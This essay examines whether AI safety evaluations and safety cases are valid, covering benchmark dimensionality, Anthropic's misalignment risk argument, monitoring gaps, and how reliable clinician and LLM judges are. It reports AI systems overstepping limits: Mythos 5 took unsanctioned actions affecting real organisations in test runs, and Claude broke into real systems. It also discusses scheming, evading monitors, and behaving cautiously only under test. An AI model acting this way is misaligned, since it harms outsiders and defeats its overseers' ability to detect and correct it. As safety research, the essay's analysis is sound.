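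The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them from the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and is lower when predictions are better. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, while a model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests scored 0.258. A single tendency to refuse therefore explains the whole HarmBench score poorly.

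Copyright was a large part of the problem. Positions on the direct and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated at only 0.451 with the direct dimension and 0.603 with the contextual one. With the copyright items removed, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only narrowly (0.278 against 0.293), so the remaining items may come close to measuring one thing.

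Mixing the items also affected comparisons between companies. Thirteen items showed a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal score, but only one did when the researchers matched models within each type of request. Stewart and colleagues warn that this matching can also hide real differences, and that the study covered only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models. Two LLM judges supplied all the labels, so any errors they share are also in the data.

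In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common dimensions across eight safety benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 models and analysed the 134 with complete scores. One dimension explained 47% of the variation in models' results and fitted the data badly. Three explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

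Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench scores correlated at 0.89 with scores on SORRY-Bench, which also rewards refusing harmful requests. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer that averages all eight benchmarks counts refusal several times, and could raise the average by making its model refuse more requests, harmful or harmless.

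These results are strong evidence against a single safety dimension, but much weaker evidence that the three named properties exist. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs. The patterns also match differences in how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged the responses on all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group matched responses against fixed strings. One of those two, AdvBench, is supposed to test refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does. We cannot tell from the study how much its dimensions reflect the models and how much they reflect the scoring. A dimension along which models differ also need not correspond to any mechanism inside a particular model.

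### Testing whether the property causes the score

Borsboom's second condition is about causes, and the best way to test a cause is to change it and observe the effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose doing this with model organisms, AI systems deliberately trained to have a known dangerous tendency. If a safety test detects the tendency in them often enough, across varied situations and scaffolds, researchers can reject the hypothesis that the test cannot detect it. The invented developer could train a copy of its chatbot to agree warmly with users' hopelessness. If the copy also scored 2%, the test would be useless for detecting that kind of harm. If the rate rose sharply, the developer would have direct evidence that the tendency affects the score. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the method does not cover a model that hides its tendency when it recognises a test.

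Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models, in a system prompt, that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. When they used this prompt for every item, the models' estimated positions on 196 HarmBench requests rose by a median of 1.69 units. For an item with a = 1 in the formula above, that multiplies the odds of passing by about five. Caution therefore affects the score, as the second condition requires, but a model that is cautious only during tests would get the same increase.

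Without interventions of this kind, researchers have to rule out other explanations one at a time, and many studies of more alarming properties have not done so. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 cases in total. Three co-authors rated each case using a written guide. For construct validity, they checked whether the study defined the property precisely, separated it from similar ones and tested alternative explanations. They rated construct validity as reasonable in seven cases, as calling for caution in 15 and as insufficient in three.

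Safety evaluations can have the same validity faults as ordinary benchmarks. One study reported that models could often tell when they were being evaluated, but they may only have remembered public test questions from their training data. Scores on a test of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, correlated moderately with scores on a general knowledge exam. In a study of self-preservation, harmful action was the model's only way to keep pursuing its goal, so its choice may have reflected problem-solving rather than a wish to survive.

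The grades are rough, since all three raters agreed on 60% of the individual scores and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24. Kappa was low partly because 78.7% of all ratings were "proceed with caution", which makes chance agreement very likely. A measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. The review is also a poor guide to what current models can do, because the raters selected studies partly for their influence and the studies covered models released up to mid-2025. Its criticisms of the test designs do not depend on the age of the models. A low grade does not mean that the danger is small, since a flawed test can miss a real property as easily as it can detect a nonexistent one.

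### Where the two accounts still disagree

Freiesleben and Zezulka, like Hood in an earlier paper, treat the accounts of Borsboom and Kane as complementary. On this view, Borsboom explains what validity is and Kane explains how to establish it. Much of the evidence above fits this reading. Anyone who wants to show that a refusal tendency exists and drives the scores will need a chain of inferences such as Kane's, and anyone evaluating that chain will have to ask whether the tendency exists.

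Kane and Borsboom still disagree about measurements based on a well-supported but false theory, such as phlogiston. A follower of Kane can say that the chemists' interpretation has since lost its support, while for Borsboom their measurements were never valid. Borsboom's definition also doesn't mention decisions or consequences, so a test can be valid even if it is put to a terrible use. Kane requires a separate evaluation of each use before anyone can call that use valid.

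The difference matters most in practice for scores that combine unlike things. A city's crime rate adds burglaries to assaults. No single "criminality" causes both, but the rate is still a fact about the city that the police can use for planning. A chatbot's rate of unsafe responses can work the same way. The claim that clinicians would call 2% of its responses unsafe, over a specified mix of conversations, does not require safety to be one property. Kane's method can support that claim if the developer specifies the mix and shows that the labels and the sample are sound. The developer also has to defend its weights, because counting a missed overdose and a cold reply equally is a judgment about their importance.

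Readers will take the claim "The model is safe for people in distress" to describe a stable disposition that extends to users the developer never tested. A developer that wants them to believe this has to show that the disposition exists and that the test result would have been different if the model lacked it.

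## Safety cases, in which evaluation scores are one part of the evidence

Even a model with a stable disposition to behave safely can be part of an unsafe service. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while the filters were off. A test of the filters could have measured how many dangerous requests they catch, but it would not have shown that they were off for some of the company's traffic.

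On the third view of what a validity argument requires, "safe" describes a system in a setting. The system includes the model, its filters and the staff who watch for trouble, and the setting includes the users and what they want. Suppose the invented developer adds a filter that blocks nine in ten of its chatbot's unsafe responses. At 100,000 conversations a week and a 2% unsafe rate, about 200 people would get an unsafe response each week instead of 2,000. If a business customer turned the filter off, the number would return to 2,000, but the model's test score would be 2% with or without the filter.

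An argument for release therefore needs a threat model, an account of who could be harmed and how. It must also cover the safeguards, the chance that staff would notice a failure, and how bad the harm would be. Kane's method places all of this in the decision inference but gives a developer little help in searching for hazards. Engineers in dangerous industries developed safety cases partly to help with that search.

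### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this chatbot is acceptably safe for adults who use our app". Its writers divide the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, which might be a test result, a design document or a record of past operation. They often draw the argument as a diagram so readers can trace each piece of evidence to the claim it supports.

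*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain required offshore oil operators to produce them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Healthcare, high-rise building and the car industry have since adopted them. A plant's operator knows the plant best, so it has to argue that the plant is safe instead of only working through a regulator's checklist.

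AI researchers have adapted safety cases to scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers while pursuing them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched three possible arguments. A developer could try to show that its model is incapable of scheming, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would prevent such harm even if the model tried to cause it.

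In a safety case from Google DeepMind, for example, the top claim was that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not want. The researchers argued that severe harm would take both great stealth and basic situational awareness, so it was enough to show that the model lacked one of them. As evidence, they reported that the model passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness.

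*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on that case and lists its defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail. They resemble Toulmin's rebuttals, except that a defeater can attack any part of the case. One of them is that both claims rest on the same method of testing. The case needs only one of the claims to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was. If a single flaw in the method would make both fail together, the chance would be only 80%, no higher than with one claim alone.

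The list also records which defeaters are still open. One is that employees who keep using AI agents may change how they work in unforeseeable ways, which, according to the paper, better arguments or more evidence cannot resolve. An open defeater does not necessarily invalidate the case. Many on the list would defeat an argument that relied only on the model's inability, but the newer case also relies on safeguards that limit what the model can do.

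### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind about real models. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model called Model 2. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic examines whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to cause catastrophic harm. It considers eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

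The report defines misalignment as a hidden property of a particular computation inside a model. The computation must be able to influence the output, and a fully informed, reasonable person would have to find the computation objectionable. On Borsboom's account, this would be a claim about a real property that can cause behaviour. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs over such a broad range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing. It is "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

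Anthropic divides the main risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. In symbols, the total is:

R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

For each part, p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the formula is an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. It helps only if someone can estimate the factors. Anthropic rates them in words such as "low" and supports the ratings with eight claims.

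| Claim | What it mainly rests on | Place in Kane's chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. | Evaluation scores | Scoring, because a model with this ability could keep misbehaviour out of the records that raters read |
| 2. Known misalignment has low expected harm. | Past incidents, and judgement about how serious they were | Decision |
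| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | Past experience, judgement about training, and an alignment assessment that includes evaluation scores | Generalization and extrapolation |
| 4. Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm. | Mostly past experience and judgement | Extrapolation |
| 5. Safeguards would probably limit the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. | Tests of the monitoring system, and judgement about how a misaligned model would act | Decision |
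| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. | Judgement | Decision |
| 7. The eight pathways cover enough of the danger. | Judgement | Decision |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low. | Judgement about attackers' abilities and motives | Decision |

Claim 3 rests on four kinds of evidence. Earlier Anthropic models showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to notice. Anthropic thinks its training is unlikely to have produced misalignment that stayed hidden until deployment, and its alignment assessment of the current models found no sign of it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* separated these kinds of evidence more clearly, with one claim for prior expectations and another for the alignment assessment. Readers could more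 easily see how much of the argument would remain if they rejected the tests.

Only Claim 1 rests mainly on evaluation scores, but much of the argument depends on it. If the models could hide misbehaviour, the clean record of earlier models, the alignment assessment and the monitoring would all mean less. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 failed, many of its other claims would too. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he doubts the value of the evidence for it because that evidence comes from tests, which a model with covert abilities might recognise.

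For Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that monitors would be watching during some of them, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of thirty attempts. But the chances of catching each attempt may not be independent. For instance, monitoring skips any step in which the model uses no tools, so monitors might read none of a model's attempts to persuade a user. A second stage of review cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. As Mowshowitz observes, these losses matter much more if they follow a pattern than if they are random.

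He also rejects Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists undetected, the company's methods have already failed to find it, so there is little reason to expect its safeguards to contain it. In the formula, u₂ has to be the share of harm that gets through when detection has failed, and that share could be large even if the safeguards usually work well. Anthropic calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" here and relies mostly on the misalignment being improbable.

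The report lists four limitations, each a defeater for a particular part of the argument. Covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1. Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears, which would weaken the alignment assessment. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would undermine Claim 4.

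Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. Anthropic's report states that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating. As Mowshowitz notes, the older rating cannot be right if the overall risk includes deliberate misalignment, because Claim 8 rates that risk alone as "low".

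### Hazards nobody scored, and errors nobody counted

The cybersecurity incidents show why a list of hazards has to include some that test results don't cover. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A score for hacking skill records whether the model found the data, so a run that harmed an outsider could still count as a success. A safety case can list harm from the test itself as a hazard.

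But safety cases can only cover the hazards their writers think of. When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the UK AISI transcripts. It also did not treat cyberattacks as a main threat model, although cyber incidents were its reason for raising the rating. Claim 7 is that no such omission matters much, and testing the eight listed pathways cannot establish that.

Safety cases also tend to omit errors that a psychometrician would look for first. None of Anthropic's eight claims addresses whether a different judge would have labelled the transcripts the same way, or whether another sample of tests would have given the same result. The diagram of the Google DeepMind case lists "2/5 stealth evaluations passed" as evidence, also with no margin of error. If those five tests were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the model's pass rate across the pool could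 plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

An error of this kind affects the rest of the safety case. If the invented developer's judge misses half of the unsafe responses, 400 people a week still receive an unsafe response after filtering, not 200. The developer's estimate of the harm would then be wrong by a factor of two, even if it described the filter, the monitoring and the emergency plan well. Each score in a safety case therefore needs its own validity argument, at least for scoring and generalization.

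### Confirmation bias

A safety case can also go wrong because of the people who write it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and left about 40% of the identified hazards open.

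Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read ambiguous evidence in its favour. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

Anthropic's argument is open to a similar objection where it relies on experience with earlier models. A clean record is evidence, but it is weaker when the new model is more capable than the old ones or when the company might have missed earlier failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, because it overlooked another set of transcripts from runs with internet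 access.

One reply to Leveson is to assign people to attack the safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an earlier Anthropic report on misalignment with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the full text of an April 2026 report, including passages it had removed from the public version. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which raised concerns about the alignment assessment. Claude's comments may be useful, but a model can hardly judge its own safety independently.

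Defeater lists are another reply, since they require the writers to record objections they cannot answer. Anthropic's four limitations partly serve this purpose, but Mowshowitz complains that the report sometimes concedes an objection and then reaches the same conclusion as before. A list helps only if each open defeater lowers confidence in the claim it challenges, or the writers explain why it doesn't.

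Independent review has the best evidence behind it here. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering records that METR, an outside organization, had requested, which exposed an error in Anthropic's own search. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine 9.2 million of them, and found no other incident as serious. A review of the written argument alone is much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication.

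### How much confidence a long argument deserves

A reader who finds each claim plausible still has to decide how far to trust the conclusion. Multiplying the claims' probabilities works only when the writers can estimate those probabilities and know how the claims depend on one another, and in the August argument most of the claims depend on Claim 1. Engineers have proposed more elaborate calculations, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) that these can give implausible results. They advised against relying on these techniques to approve critical systems without further validation.

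Ratings in words avoid false precision, but they are hard to check. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 (2026), changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk "low". The incidents may well justify the higher rating. But without definitions of "low" and "very low", an outsider cannot tell how much more danger the company saw, or what evidence would raise the rating to "medium".

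A more useful way to express doubt is to name the claims the conclusion depends on most and state what would overturn them. For the August report, that would mean specifying what result on a test of covert capabilities would lead Anthropic to abandon Claim 1, and which other ratings would then change. This gives no overall probability, but it helps a reviewer see which claims to check and makes it harder for the company to keep its conclusion despite unfavorable results.

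### Which claims survive the sceptic

A sceptic can accept all these improvements and still deny that any set of test scores could show that a model is "safe" without qualification. Such a claim covers every user, setting and kind of harm, including harms nobody has imagined, while a test covers only the situations its makers chose. Clean results, however many, cannot prove that a model never does something, though one confirmed failure disproves it.

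Weaknesses in current tests strengthen the sceptic's position. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI describes evaluations for misalignment as "still nascent", because they must establish what a model will do and not just what it can do. An earlier UK AISI report, which Transformer quotes in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, criticised many scheming evaluations because they "lack hypotheses and control conditions". *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* adds that it is unsafe to report a single behavioural number alone. Cheap automated measures make errors that do not average out, and people find these errors only by reading the transcripts.

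The sceptic's reasoning also applies to aircraft and bridges, which people sensibly use every day. Engineers argue only that a bridge is acceptably safe for a stated load and lifetime, with regular inspections. They can also draw on long records of how similar structures fail, and a newly trained model has no such record. The sceptic is therefore right that evaluation scores cannot show a model to be safe without qualification, but that does not make the scores worthless.

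Tests can still support several narrower claims. They can show that a danger exists, and the nine UK AISI runs are enough to establish that Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned actions in that setting. Tests can also support a comparison between two models on the same scenarios, or an estimated rate of unsafe responses over a defined pool of scenarios, if the labels and the sample are sound. Some claims about inability are also secure, particularly when they depend on the system's design. For example, a chatbot with no access to email cannot email a user's family, however it behaves in a test.

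*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. The invented developer could defend a claim of the second kind, such as that, with the filter running, it expects between 200 and 400 of the 100,000 weekly conversations to contain a response that clinicians would call unsafe. It would need evidence for each of Kane's four inferences and for the filter. If the developer updates the model, or a customer turns off the filter, the developer has to make the argument again.

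## Whether the ratings are correct

The estimate of 200 to 400 unsafe conversations a week assumes that the developer's judge catches at least half of the unsafe responses and never flags a safe one. The developer cannot confirm either assumption from the 20 flags in the test. It has to compare the judge's labels with labels it has better reason to trust, usually those of clinicians. Before that, it has to find out whether clinicians agree with one another.

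### The rubric and the people who apply it

Raters work from a rubric, a written guide to what counts as unsafe. Rubrics for conversations about mental health are hard to write because the same behaviour can help one user and harm another. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users representing five psychological vulnerabilities. LLM judges scored the replies on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk. Under their rubric, reassurance is a problem only when it does further damage, such as endorsing a harmful belief or discouraging the user from seeking help, so a rater has to work out what the user believes before deciding whether a kind reply is safe.

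Worked examples, practice sessions and narrower questions can make raters more consistent. One question in VERA-MH is whether the chatbot asked the user a direct question to confirm the risk, which anyone can check in the transcript. Rating whether the reply was empathetic requires far more judgment.

Even experienced professionals disagree about how to rate a response. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI used these reviews to report that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o. A strict clinician and a lenient one could both accept that comparison and still disagree about how often either model fails.

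### Agreement beyond chance

OpenAI's figures are for percent agreement, the share of responses that two raters label alike. Raters who labelled at random would also agree some of the time, and if both called nearly everything safe, they would agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

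Suppose two clinicians label the invented developer's 1,000 responses, and each marks 20 unsafe.

| | Clinician B: unsafe | Clinician B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: unsafe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Clinician A: safe | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If raters A and B each consider 20 of 1,000 responses unsafe, and B passes 15 of the 20 that A considers unsafe, they still agree on 970 responses, or 97%. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.961, so kappa is only 0.23. An LLM judge that labelled every response safe would agree with A 98% of the time, more often than B does, but its kappa would be 0.

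The same arithmetic makes OpenAI's figures hard to interpret. Agreement of 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians called half of the responses undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they called one in five undesirable. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair, but its post gives only the agreement percentages.

LLM judges can also agree often because failures are rare. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), two LLM judges graded how well nine models defended their answers to moral dilemmas. The judges agreed on 99.1% of 72,587 decisions about whether a defence failed a criterion, but most models rarely failed. For the two models that failed about half the time, the judges disagreed on at least one criterion in roughly 30% of the defences, compared with 10.4% overall. The rarity of failures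 doesn't fully explain this difference, since one of those two models was also a judge and the other often ignored the required answer format.

Percent agreement can also mislead when unsafe responses are common. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts labelled 100 counselling dialogues from a benchmark of harmful behaviour. An LLM judge agreed with them 77.9% to 86.8% of the time and caught more than 91% of the dialogues they called harmful, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. These figures imply that the judge also flagged about half or more of the dialogues the experts considered harmless. *MHSafeEval* concludes that the judge aligns well with expert judgment, which is too generous if the judge is used to estimate a rate.

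Kappa can also be low partly because one label dominates, as in the review of loss-of-control studies. If evaluators publish the four counts, as in the table above, readers can calculate either statistic and see which way the disagreements went.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. One common version is:

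ICC = σ²(responses) / [σ²(responses) + σ²(raters) + σ²(residual)]

The σ² terms are variances. The rater term covers consistent differences in strictness between raters, and the residual covers everything else. Suppose one clinician scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. Their scores correlate perfectly, but the ICC is 0.33 because they disagree about how bad each response is.

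*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports even less agreement among three psychiatrists. Each rated the same 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using a shared rubric and five-point scales. The ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, the subject of the invented developer's test. For one factor, a related statistic called Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than chance would predict.

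The clinicians' agreement in VERA-MH was 0.77 on a similar chance-corrected scale. The two studies used different statistics and material, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that VERA-MH's raters chose among a few labelled categories and judged specific actions.

### Comparing a judge with clinicians

To validate an LLM judge, evaluators have clinicians label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's labels. They settle disagreements between clinicians by majority vote or discussion, and treat the resulting "gold labels" as correct for this check. They can then calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe responses it marks unsafe) and specificity (the share of safe responses it marks safe).

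Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States and checked their medical licences. The doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges, spread evenly over the judge's ten score levels so that it included plenty of bad replies. They saw neither the judge's scores nor the name of the chatbot. They gave 488 ratings from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful), and at least two doctors rated 104 of the exchanges.

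Individual doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's scores and at 0.41 with one another's. The ICC between doctors was 0.31. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. That is a fair reading, but such weak agreement between doctors is a low standard to meet. Few of the doctors were known to have relevant expertise. The ten who gave a specialty were six family doctors, three non-specialists and an anaesthetist.

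The correlation also cannot show whether the judge is too lenient. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average score before comparing, which removes differences in strictness. A judge that scored every reply three points too low would have the same correlation, except for the effect of scores being cut off at the bottom of the scale. A developer that wants to report an unsafe rate needs to know how often the judge and the clinicians disagree about whether a reply is safe.

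Other checks in the audit gave higher figures but were weaker tests. The judge almost always told deliberately harmful replies from deliberately good ones, but a chatbot had written those replies from the rubric's descriptions, so the contrast was probably much plainer than in real conversations. A psychiatrist's ratings of whole conversations agreed with the judge's (ICC 0.73), but the psychiatrist was the paper's lead author and had helped write the simulated users.

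VERA-MH provides stronger evidence for its main judge, GPT-4o. The judge's ratings agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.87). When Bentley and colleagues added the judge to the clinicians as another rater, overall agreement fell by only 0.01. Yet GPT-4o was among the judges that missed some of the most harmful behaviour, so a judge's ratings can agree closely with clinicians' overall and still miss important cases.

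Adding LLM judges does not necessarily make ratings more accurate. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a single LLM judge with a jury of several in rating responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. The single judge matched the human consensus slightly better. A jury can cancel out errors that its members make independently, but not the ones they share.

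### Errors that go the same way

LLM judges tend to be lenient. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared LLM judges with human annotators, who rated ten responses to each of 1,000 conversations. The LLM judges broadly followed the human ratings but gave higher scores.

A judge may also rate its own writing more leniently. Weilnhammer and colleagues used four of the chatbots they had tested as judges, and found that the chatbots rated their own replies as less concerning than the other judges did. The researchers found no general leniency towards other models from the same company, so the bias may be limited to a model's own replies. It also does not affect every task. In the study of moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed its own defences about as often as an OpenAI model failed them. A developer can avoid the problem by using a judge other than the chatbot under test,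 and can check for the effect by having a second company's model relabel a sample.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect its ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges instructions with a few typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They used item response theory to measure how much these changes altered the relation between a judge's ratings and the estimated quality of the material, and treated variation below 0.10 as acceptable. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, the variation was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. No judge gave consistent results on every criterion, though none of the tasks concerned safety.

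The mental-health audit found much less sensitivity to wording. Its judge's scores barely changed when the researchers paraphrased the rubric or rewrote the general instructions, with an ICC of 0.96 in both tests. This may be because the rubric was about 5,000 words long, as Choi and colleagues found that detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording. A developer should therefore test its own prompt instead of relying on results for someone else's.

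The style of the response is harder to control, because it depends on the chatbot. Attackers try to get past a chatbot's safety training with disguised or unusual requests, and the replies may look nothing like the ones used to validate the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), cited in Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), concludes that LLM judges do not reliably measure how well models resist such attacks. A judge's sensitivity on ordinary replies is therefore poor evidence of its sensitivity on replies to an attack. As a simple test of whether style affects the judge, the invented developer could take responses that clinicians called unsafe, rewrite them in a warmer tone with a crisis line number at the end, and check whether the judge still flags them.

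### Simple and elaborate grading prompts

A developer that finds such errors may try to build a more elaborate grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting an LLM to grade open-ended answers. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into weighted sub-criteria, score checklist items one by one, or tune the prompt automatically on artificial examples.

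The researchers tried the methods on four sets of human-graded material, including responses to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Three people had labelled each HarmBench response, so they added up the labels to get a score from 0 to 3. The researchers measured how far each grader's scores were from the human scores on average, as a share of the scale.

| Method, using GPT-4.1 on HarmBench | Average error |
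|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.098 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.235 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.436 |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 0.469 |

The simple prompt was not always the best. Checklists sometimes helped smaller models grade biology answers, and automatic tuning worked nearly as well as the simple prompt for GPT-4.1 mini on HarmBench (0.116 against 0.114). Still, more elaborate methods often made the grading worse, and nobody could have known which ones would fail without comparing their ratings with human labels.

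The report also found that the best grader did at least as well as non-experts, for less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison involved only three non-experts on each of two tasks, essay marking and biology, so it is weak evidence about safety labels. Average error has the same weakness as percent agreement when unsafe responses are rare. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a grader that passes every response has an average error of only 0.02. Dev and colleagues caution against treating human labels as a gold standard, because human graders make mistakes.

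### Reliability coefficients that do not describe the judge

Gold labels take time to produce, so evaluators may want to calculate a reliability coefficient from the judge's verdicts alone. Zhu tested this with 210 short answers to science questions. Each answer had a ten-point checklist, and Zhu built the answers by including or omitting a sentence for each point, so the correct verdicts were known for certain. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the points.

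Zhu first calculated KR-20, a coefficient that test makers have used since 1937:

KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²]

K is the number of points on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers that the judge credits with point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not use the correct verdicts. The coefficient is high when an answer that earns one point tends to earn the others too.

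KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones. It therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect marker would have got almost the same value. The coefficient mostly reflected how Zhu had built the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed, making the answers more varied raised the average KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The real judge's KR-20 was so close to the error-free value partly by luck, because its errors came in clusters, which can raise the coefficient. Scattered errors at the same rate would have lowered it to about 0.47.

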